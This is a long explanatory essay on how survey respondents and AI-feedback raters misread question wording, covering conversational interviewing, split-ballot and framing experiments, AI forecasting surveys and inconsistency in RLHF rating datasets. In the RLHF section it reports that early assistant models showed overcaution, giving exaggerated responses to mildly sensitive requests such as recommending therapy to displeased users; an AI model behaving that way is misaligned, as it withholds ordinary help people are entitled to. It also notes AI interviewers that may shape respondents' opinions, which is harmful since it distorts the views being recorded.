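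People also clicked for the full official definition more often when researchers added an irrelevant part of it to the question, such as a remark that live-in servants count as living in the home. They did so 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the plain question. Adding a relevant part had no such effect (21.4%). The irrelevant detail may have made people think the question was more complicated than it looked.

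Conrad and Schober point out in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification* that interviewers don't always notice misunderstandings either. Respondents do give signs of trouble, such as pausing, saying "um", or describing their circumstances instead of answering. In face-to-face conversational interviews in the Netherlands, respondents looked away 28% of the time while giving answers that later proved unreliable, and 15% of the time while giving reliable ones. The interviewers had no instructions to watch for this, and they didn't offer more help when respondents looked away.

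### Asking people what they understood

Other studies ask respondents what they took a question to mean. William Belson was doing this kind of research by 1981, and Conrad and Schober cite his work as evidence that everyday notions vary between people, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

In one study, 125 people answered a US government survey about tobacco by telephone, filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the terms to mean, and then answered the survey again with the official definitions printed beside the questions. According to Conrad and Schober's 2005 review, respondents' understanding differed from the official definitions on at least one point 59% of the time, and in 45% of those cases they later corrected their answers.

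Together these figures imply that about 27% of answers were unreliable and based on a misreading of the question, although some of those would have changed on a second asking anyway. If any departure from the official definition counts as drift, the drift rate was 59%. Most of this drift was harmless. For example, someone who thinks that "cigarettes" includes cigars, but has never smoked anything, still gives the right answer. These questionnaires revealed such misreadings, which the telephone study could not have detected by checking answers.

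People interpreted even the survey's seemingly clear opening question, whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life, in different ways. Some counted cigars or marijuana, while others left out cigarettes they had only puffed on or hadn't bought themselves. In the full report, *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (2018), which covers 131 interviews, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad found that 12% of respondents gave a different answer once they had the definition. The question sorts people into smokers and non-smokers, so an error also affects which questions they get next. Some explanations during the interview failed to correct misunderstandings, and some seemed to make them worse.

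Survey designers also check how people understand questions before a survey starts. In *cognitive interviewing*, a researcher asks a few people to think aloud as they go through a draft questionnaire, or to say in their own words what a question is asking. The survey methodologists Schaeffer and Presser list this among the methods now used alongside the traditional comparison of two wordings. It is good at revealing that a misreading exists, but with so few people, researchers can learn little about how common the misreading is. They will also miss the rarer misreadings, which were the majority in the furniture case.

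People's accounts of how they understood a question may not match how they understood it when they answered. The German students who defined the "educational contribution", for example, may have worked out their definition only when asked for it. The interviewer's probing can also distort the results. Conrad, Davis and colleagues warn in the title of a 2025 article in methods, data, analyses that it "Can Promote Acquiescence", the tendency to agree with whatever is asked. Asking "Did you take 'helpful' to mean informative?" is therefore riskier than asking "What did you take 'helpful' to mean?"

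### The case for fixed wording

Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, give two reasons why survey organisations tell interviewers not to explain questions. Fixed wording is cheap, and it is expected to limit the errors that interviewers introduce. An interviewer who explains a question can explain it wrongly or hint at an answer, and if interviewers explain it differently, their respondents' answers may no longer be comparable.

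In the 2000 study, conversational interviewing lengthened the median interview from 5 minutes to 9. That is a smaller increase than in the laboratory, perhaps because complicated cases were rarer, but it would still be expensive in a survey of thousands. People didn't refuse conversational interviews noticeably more often, but they had already agreed to two calls and completed the first. Nobody knew whether they would tolerate a conversational interview that lasted an hour.

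Wrong explanations were uncommon. The five conversational interviewers gave definitions for 121 questions, and those definitions were accurate for 116 of them. But five interviewers are too few to settle whether results depend more on who asks the questions when interviewers can explain them.

Statisticians measure that dependence with the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, which describes how much more alike two answers are when the same interviewer collected them. If each interviewer questions m people, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 interviewers question 50 people each, and 40% of those people bought furniture, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points when ρ is zero. When ρ is 0.02, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises to 2.2 points. A script could avoid that increase, but if it leads enough people to count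 their lamps as furniture that the estimate is 5 points too high, the typical error is 5.2 points, and questioning more people will barely reduce it.

*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) compared conversational and standardized interviewing in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and rarely increased the correlation among answers collected by the same interviewer. Where it did, the increase was slight, and the reduction in bias more than made up for it. This is the best evidence on the objection that conversational interviewing increases interviewer effects, and it mostly answers that objection for questions of fact.

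Twelve studies have compared the two styles, across different languages and ways of interviewing, and answers were consistently more accurate with explanation. Conrad or Schober worked on nearly all the experiments described here, so more studies by other teams would be useful. Dykema, Lepkowski and Blixt independently compared answers to a question about doctor visits with health records, and found that respondents were more accurate when interviewers had substantially changed the wording. Nobody recorded what the changes were, but they probably made the question clearer, since random changes would be unlikely to improve accuracy.

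Opinion questions are a harder case than factual ones, and closer to what AI companies ask of raters. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, re-asked ten questions from a consumer survey of 490 people. Half were factual and half were about opinions, such as whether the country would have "good times financially" in the coming year. Explanations led to more changed answers, and the benefit was no greater for opinions than for facts. But the study used changed answers as its measure of quality. Researchers can use a list to confirm that a changed answer about purchases was a correction, but a changed opinion may mean that the person understood the question better or that the definition swayed them. In 2000, Conrad and Schober had declined to extend their own results to opinions, partly because it was unclear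 whether anyone could explain such questions without influencing the answers.

### Letting a machine explain

A computer can offer definitions without a trained interviewer. In two laboratory experiments, Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) tested a web survey that offered a definition when a respondent took too long to answer. People answered more accurately when they could request a definition, and especially so when the system also offered one unprompted. The system was better at detecting when respondents needed help if it took their age into account. Söderström and Shatte (2021) gave some respondents a chatbot to consult while they filled in a questionnaire with deliberately confusing items, and found a modest improvement in data quality.

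Definitions can also appear with the question. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, gave 1,014 web respondents written definitions, spoken ones, both or none. One question asked about hours of television, and its definition excluded anything streamed or recorded. Definitions brought answers closer to the intended meaning, and the best results came from short bullet points combined with a brief, colloquial recording. Adding definitions to a rater's screen would be inexpensive, but they can only prevent misreadings that somebody has foreseen.

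Interviewers built on large language models could in principle do what the conversational interviewers did, at any scale, but so far researchers have mostly used them for other purposes. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, use them to conduct large numbers of in-depth interviews. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), chatbots asked 1,800 people to elaborate on their answers and sorted the replies into categories during the conversation. The sorting worked moderately well, but people's tendency to agree led to some false positives.

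Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested a telephone interviewer that read questions exactly as worded. They called 104 members of a US survey panel, 30 of whom completed the main version of the survey. An earlier version of the interviewer sometimes misinterpreted answers. For example, when someone said "liberal" and the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. The researchers changed it to ask. This follow-up clarifies the respondent's answer, whereas Kelly's assistant needed to clarify the question. The trial measured completion rates and satisfaction, not whether the answers were correct.

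OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes a pilot on employment that comes closer to the babysitter problem. When people's work didn't fit the listed categories, a language model asked them a few follow-up questions to find the category that applied or record why none did. This can catch a misreading that people haven't noticed, but only if they have noticed that the options don't fit. Someone who babysits for three families and confidently reports three jobs would not get the follow-up questions.

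None of these language-model trials repeated the 1997 experiment with a model in place of the interviewer. The receipts, floor plans and correct answers already exist, so such a test would be fairly cheap to run. It would also show how often the model explains a definition wrongly, which could be compared with the rate of about 5% for human interviewers.

The old worry that interviewers influence people's answers applies to AI interviewers too. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 US adults gave their views on immigration or tariffs, some of them to a chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions. The chatbot drew out much more information, but the conversation may also have altered the opinions it was meant to record. In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion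 Research concluded in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that existing standards don't fully cover the problems AI raises for surveys.

One of those problems follows from the formula for interviewer variance. With 20 human interviewers, differences in how they explain "furniture" partly cancel out, and a researcher can compare the interviewers to see how much they differ. If one AI system conducts every interview, m is the entire sample. Any slant in its explanations affects every respondent, and there is no second interviewer to compare it with. Randomly assigning respondents to several differently built interviewers would at least let a researcher detect any slant the systems don't share.

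## Experiments that change the wording and compare the answers

Researchers can compare question wordings as they compare interviewers, by assigning respondents at random. In a *split-ballot experiment*, they give randomly chosen halves of a sample different wordings of one question. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause. Researchers don't need to know the correct answer, so the design is cheaper than a known-answer study and also works for opinions. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, traces such comparisons back a century and notes that researchers haven't always run them to find flaws in questions.

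Giving everyone both versions would show who changes their answer, but people who see both often notice the similarity and make their answers match. Splitting the sample avoids this at some cost in precision. If a share p₁ of n₁ people say yes to one version, and p₂ of n₂ people say yes to the other, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

When opinion is about evenly divided, researchers need about 1,570 people in each half of the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. For a 20-point difference, they need only 100 in each half. The most famous wording effects are at least 20 points.

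### Forbidding and not allowing

In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, half of a sample of Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook feature on the study, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

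Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in national surveys in the 1970s. Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches by then, but the gap remained. Klein and colleagues (2014) ran it again in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found a larger effect than Rugg had. The effect varies with the topic and the sample. A meta-analysis by Bregje Holleman, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, found a large average effect, but its size differed considerably between experiments. People said no to both versions more often than consistent answers would allow.

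One explanation, from Hippler and Schwarz's *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), is that indifferent people favor neither forbidding a thing nor allowing it, so they say no to whichever question they get. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. To illustrate with Rugg's percentages, if 54% say yes to forbidding, 25% say yes to allowing, and nobody would say yes to both, then the other 21% would say no to both, which accounts for the whole gap.

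It's less obvious whether these people have misread anything. Understanding a question and choosing a response are separate steps in Tourangeau's scheme, and the verb could affect either. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) used correlations to test whether the two verbs bring different attitudes to mind or only affect how people turn the same attitude into yes or no. In the first case, a person's answers to "forbid" questions should agree better with their answers to other "forbid" questions than with their answers to "allow" questions on the same subjects. In the second, they should agree about equally well with both.

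The evidence favors the second account. In a later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman concludes that people translate similar attitudes into different answers, and that the two questions are equally valid measures. So Rugg's 21-point gap could occur even if the drift rate were zero. Either question would rank people fairly well by tolerance. But neither percentage is the single correct share of Americans who opposed the speeches, because each depends on how strongly someone has to feel before saying yes.

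A system can misread what a user wants even when the user understands the question perfectly. Suppose a phone assistant asks, "Should I block weekly summaries from this app?" The user, who doesn't care, says no, and the assistant concludes that the user wants the summaries. If it had asked whether to allow them, the same user would also have said no, and it would have concluded the opposite. The fault is in the response model, which treats "no, don't block" as "yes, allow". Offering "I don't mind" as an answer would probably help, but a clearer definition of "summary" would not.

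### "200 people will be saved"

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. Under the first, 200 people would be saved. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody would. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program. The difference of 50 points is about ten times its standard error. In the replications by Klein and colleagues, the effect was roughly half the original size but clearly present.

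All the programs save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman took the reversal as evidence for their prospect theory, in which people avoid risks when an outcome looks like a gain and take them when it looks like a loss. On this view, people understand the options but choose inconsistently, because whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss depends on how it is described.

The psychologist David Mandel disputes the first half of that. He argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the certain program is better in the first version than in the second. Suppose a reader takes "at least" to mean about 50 more. In the first version, the certain program saves 250 people and the gamble saves 200 on average, so the certain program is better. In the second version, 450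 people die under the certain program, compared with an average of 400 under the gamble, so the gamble is better. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would choose as most of the students did.

Mandel varied the wording of an earlier wording experiment. He found the usual effect with the original text, but it disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". In another experiment, he asked people how they had understood the numbers. Most said "at least", and the effect appeared among them but not among those who had taken the numbers as exact.

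These results have not held up well. Data Colada, a blog where behavioral scientists check published findings, describes a repeat of the "exactly" test in which the framing effect persisted despite the added word. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) taught people the exact meaning with instructions and examples, then quizzed them on it. People who understood that saving 200 meant that the other 400 would die still showed a robust framing effect. The original text may also not have been ambiguous enough to support Mandel's argument, since it told readers to assume that the figures were the "exact scientific estimate".

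Mandel asked people how they had read the number only after they had chosen, and someone who has just picked the certain program has a reason to remember it as saving "at least" 200. The same difficulty arises with the German students who defined the "educational contribution" only when asked. But defenders of the "at least" reading have a reply to fuzzy-trace theory, one of the main rival theories. It holds that people reduce the numbers to a gist, so that the first choice becomes "some people will be saved" against "maybe some, maybe none". If "some" means "some and possibly all", as it often does, then the gist is also a lower bound, and the descriptions that people compare in the two versions aren't equivalent.

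Another defense of the students, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that people don't choose their descriptions at random. A doctor who tells a patient that 80% of people survive an operation, rather than that 20% die, may be hinting that she recommends it, and the patient would be sensible to take the hint. The two statements are logically equivalent but convey different information when a person chooses to say one of them. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes an error, which violates some rational norm, often in a contrived experiment, from a mistake, which is a bad result in the conditions people actually live in. Showing that people make errors therefore doesn't establish that they make mistakes.

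The "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices, but the effect can occur without it. If people read "at least", a system that learns from their choices should write "exactly" and go back to relying on its response model. If the description itself changes what people prefer, more precise wording won't produce a single preference to learn, and the system would do better to show both descriptions together or record that the preference depends on the description.

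### What "probable" means in the Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman also wrote the Linda problem, published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked students which was more probable, that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the 142 students given only these two options, 85% chose the second.

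It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and, if she is a bank teller, a 90% chance that she is also a feminist, the chance that she is both is 4.5%. Tversky and Kahneman called the students' answer the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

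Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people answered a different question. Their argument, like Schwarz's, starts from Grice, who held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims: they give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say what they believe to be true, keep to the point, and speak clearly. Listeners rely on this to work out meanings that the words alone don't contain. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is open, though the passer-by hasn't said so, because the remark would otherwise be beside the point.

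If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the answer would be the same for anyone. A cooperative speaker wouldn't give several details about Linda's character and then ask a question to which none of them matters. In ordinary speech, "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "what one would expect", and these meanings make the description relevant. A reader who settles on one of them and picks the feminist bank teller has answered sensibly, and the choice would be the result of semantic drift rather than bad reasoning.

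When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people what "probable" meant in the problem, many gave non-mathematical meanings. They then had some people judge how typical Linda was of each group before judging how probable each option was. A cooperative speaker wouldn't ask the same thing twice, so "probable" now had to mean something other than "typical". Fewer people then broke the conjunction rule. This is better evidence than the paraphrases alone, because the theory predicted which way the answers would move.

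Asking about frequencies has a stronger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer told people about 200 women who fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. Few people gave a larger number for the second group. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with a question about a men's health survey. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% did.

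Both sides can explain these numbers. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, asking "how many" leaves only the mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing individuals makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, so people reason better about a question they already understood. Hertwig and Kahneman eventually designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported them in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), but they still disagreed afterward.

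A reader who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may also take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since a speaker who offers two options normally intends a contrast. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and gave 75 people a version in which the first option was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. In that version, 57% still chose the other option, compared with 85% with the original wording. The drop is consistent with a good deal of misreading in the original, but this misreading doesn't explain why a majority still chose the other option.

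Hertwig, with other colleagues, later argued that people misread the word "and". For example, an invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to everyone who is either, not only to people who are both. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) used the group's procedure to check how people interpreted "and", and got results that contradicted the group's claims. This misreading has the weakest support of those proposed.

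Charness, Karni and Levin also found that fewer people made the fallacy when they could earn a small payment for the correct answer, and fewer still when they could discuss the problem in pairs or groups of three. They took this as a sign that the fallacy matters less in real decisions than psychologists had supposed. But the payment may have worked partly by changing how people interpreted the question. An offer to pay for the correct answer implies that there is one, which rules out reading the question as "what would you expect of Linda?" Their result can't distinguish this effect from people thinking harder.

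Misreading, particularly of the word "probable", is a better explanation here than in the disease problem, but it isn't a complete one. Both problems are also unusual because psychologists have spent decades proposing readings and testing them one at a time, while someone designing an ordinary question for raters usually has one afternoon.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs a large survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It randomly assigns each participant one of two questions. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The other asks about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For each group, the researchers combine the answers into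 a single forecast and report the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, already reported a much later date for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), on the 2023 survey, calls the difference surprising. The gap also exists at the early end of the forecasts, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from 2024, but the comparison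 above ends with the 2023 survey.

The gap between the dates matters here, but the dates themselves are outdated as forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel questioned in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected nine months earlier.

The occupations question seems designed to keep respondents from confusing what AI could do with what people would let it do. It excludes jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi nevertheless suggests that some respondents may have been thinking of adoption, because they expected people to bar AI from at least one job. He would like to see clarifying questions. Nobody knows how many respondents read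 the question this way, but it is evidently an easy mistake even for careful readers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a professional review of the field, describes the occupations estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's instructions excluded deployment.

The tasks question could just as well be the one people misinterpret. "Every task" is abstract, and a researcher may think of the tasks that come to mind first, such as writing code or reading scans, and overlook fitting a pipe in an old house. People who are asked about occupations may be less likely to forget plumbing. If so, the occupations question is closer to the intended one, and the date given for tasks is too early.

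The two groups also differed because only the occupations group had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off, however the final question is worded. So the survey shows the combined effect of a different noun, a different definition and four extra questions. To separate them, AI Impacts could use four groups instead of two and independently randomize the noun and whether the questions about the four jobs come first.

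AI Impacts worded its survey questions carefully. According to its 2025 *FAQ* on methods, the team tested them in cognitive interviews and keeps several versions of important questions because earlier surveys had shown that the answers depend on the wording. For dates, it asks some people for the year in which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Most surveys ask only one version, so nobody finds out whether another would have changed the answer by decades.

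AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends pooling the answers to the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is more honest than quoting whichever median suits an argument, but pooling makes sense only if both groups of respondents gave noisy answers to the same question. If one group was thinking about feasibility and the other about adoption, the combined forecast is an average of answers to two different questions, and the date for either one could be far from the middle of the range.

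A gap between forecasts for two milestones isn't always a wording effect. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. Those definitions describe different events, so the intended query changes too and the forecasts should differ. The gap between answers to the tasks and occupations questions is hard to explain this way, because under the survey's own definitions one event entails the other.

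Researchers can also misinterpret an answer after the respondent has given it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panelists would say, in 2030, that a given scenario best matched the state of AI. The average for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected its report after critics objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ widely. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and 77% would pick one other scenario would answer 23%, but would think the rapid scenario had almost no chance of being the panel's most common choice. The experts may all have read the question correctly, even though the first report treated their answers as answers to a different one.

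### What a difference in the answers establishes

Suppose that everyone answers honestly and that misreading is the only thing that can change an answer. Let p be the share who would say yes if they all read the question as intended. Under a wording with drift rate d₁, only the misreaders can depart from that, so the observed share s₁ is within d₁ of p. The same is true of a second wording, which gives

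|s₁ − s₂| ≤ d₁ + d₂

A gap therefore sets a minimum for the sum of the two drift rates. If misreading were the only cause of the disease result, the 50-point gap would mean that the rates add up to at least 50%. But half of the people could have misread the first version and none the second, or the reverse, or a quarter could have misread each. We can't tell from the two percentages which of these happened. If something besides misreading also changes the answers, as it apparently does with "forbid" and "allow", the rates could add up to less than the gap.

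The size of the gap between two sets of answers doesn't show which wording is better. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked people for the probability of human extinction. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the percentage answers by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts argues that this doesn't mean the people who gave percentages had a tiny number in mind and couldn't express it, because they would have rounded such a number to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. It also points out that the effect has been found only once, and that even if it is real, the new answers may not be more reliable. The examples could have lowered people's estimates just as easily as the percentage format could have raised them.

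When two wordings produce the same answers, the minimum in the formula is zero, which is compatible with any drift rate. The AI Impacts survey, for example, asks about the risk of disaster from AI in four ways. One question is about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The other three ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One of these three limits the cause to people's inability to control AI, and another limits the period to 100 years. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. AI Impacts cites this agreement as evidence that the result is robust, which is true of the number itself.

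Oddly, the question about inability to control AI had the higher median, 10%, even though it described a narrower event than AI causing the disaster in any way and so should have been no more probable. As in the Linda problem, a more specific description may seem more likely because it supplies a story. But different people answered each version, and most of them chose round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could turn a median of 5% into 10%.

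The four medians also don't show what the researchers were imagining, which AI Impacts lists among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote comments about dangers other than extinction, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they gave. Under any of the four wordings, a researcher thinking of a permanent dictatorship and one thinking of everyone's death could both answer 5%.

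## What human feedback data show about how raters read their instructions

In RLHF, one misread word in the instructions can affect a whole dataset, and the words are often vague. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let raters for an early chatbot use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. The company hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

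Early models from that project gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attributes this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and changing the balance partly fixed it. Raters could have caused the same problem by counting any unsupervised advice as harmful, but nobody can tell from the labels whether they did.

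A company can also define "helpful" for its raters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) instructs raters to ignore safety and morality when they score helpfulness, and to judge only the quality, clarity and completeness of the information. A clear guide to picking a neighbor's lock should therefore get a high helpfulness score. This definition leaves raters little room to take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive".

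Sometimes the designers haven't decided which question they mean to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, give evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks, or exercise some authority of their own over what the system does. The question "Is this output offensive?" could be meant in any of these three ways. Suppose a rater sees a crude joke. She knows the company bans such jokes, thinks most people would laugh at this one, and believes adults should be free to ask for it. She would say yes if asked whether the joke breaks company policy, but no if asked whether most people would find it offensive or whether the system should be prevented from producing it.

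D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is part survey research and part content moderation. They find that RLHF does badly by the standards of survey research at establishing that its questions measure what they are supposed to measure, and at defining whose opinions it is collecting. They read OpenAI's technical reports and product documents from 2017 onward and conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate whose values it serves.

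They also describe raters as tightly instructed, whereas Buyl and colleagues think raters have far too much latitude. Both could be right, since long instructions can settle most cases but leave raters to decide what to do when two rules conflict. Outsiders who can't see the instructions have to look for signs of misreading in the answers.

### One reply, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds, which they treat as points on a continuum.

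| Kind of answer | What the rater is doing | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having an opinion | Leave the answer out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading properly | Fix the question or screen the raters |
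| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, which may still be unsettled | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A rater can score the same item again later, score the same content in different words, compare the same two replies in the opposite order, or score several items that involve the same value. Someone with a real opinion should give similar answers each time. Most feedback datasets don't include such repeats, so the researchers searched two datasets for accidental ones.

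PRISM contains scores from about 1,400 people for replies by 21 language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified this case and 24 others as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive.

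Four cases were measurement artifacts. In one, the model had only repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other. The last case was a genuine but unsettled preference.

Drift could also explain the ratings of the greeting. A person might give "Hi there!" a 10 if they think the scale measures how much they got out of a reply, but 100 if they think it measures whether anything was wrong with the reply, and they could switch between these readings from one day to the next. Nobody asked the rater, so both this explanation and the idea that the rater had no opinion are guesses.

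Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgment to classify the inconsistencies, and they counted all 18 about greetings and other generic remarks as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but it is weak support because they based the classification partly on the type of content. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

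Their broader estimates of inconsistency are probably too high. They report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to include many pairs of different replies to the same prompt, and a good reply and a bad one should get different scores.

### Rating similar requests

In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Raters had to imagine that an AI assistant gave the sender a helpful and accurate answer. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of a 100, and told raters to use their own values for everything in between.

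Raters can drift from these instructions. One of the prompts that divided them most asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Under the instructions, raters should consider what an accurate answer could lead to, but they could easily rate how disturbing the request sounds instead, or how worried they would be about the person who sent it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this dataset. In three of the pairs, they judged the two prompts equally harmful despite the different wording, and they compared the two ratings each person gave.

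| Pair | Average rating of each prompt | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts have almost identical average ratings, so a split-ballot experiment would probably have found no wording effect. But more than a fifth of the people who rated both changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down.

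The evidence that the paired prompts are equivalent is weaker, because a single researcher decided which pairs were. One rater gave 100 to the reactor prompt that asks how to override boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to the one that asks how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Somebody who knows nothing about reactors could take the second prompt for an engineering question. In the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the ratings scored the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

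These comparisons also change what the rater judges while keeping the question the same. They can show that people interpret a request about boron differently depending on its wording, but not what people take "harmful" to mean.

A small supplementary survey has the same limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two pairs showed a statistically significant difference. They also report that only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. This is hard to reconcile with the average unless those two changed theirs by far more than 15 points. The survey is a reason to run a proper experiment, but it supports few conclusions on its own.

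### Removing the inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency matters for training, Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

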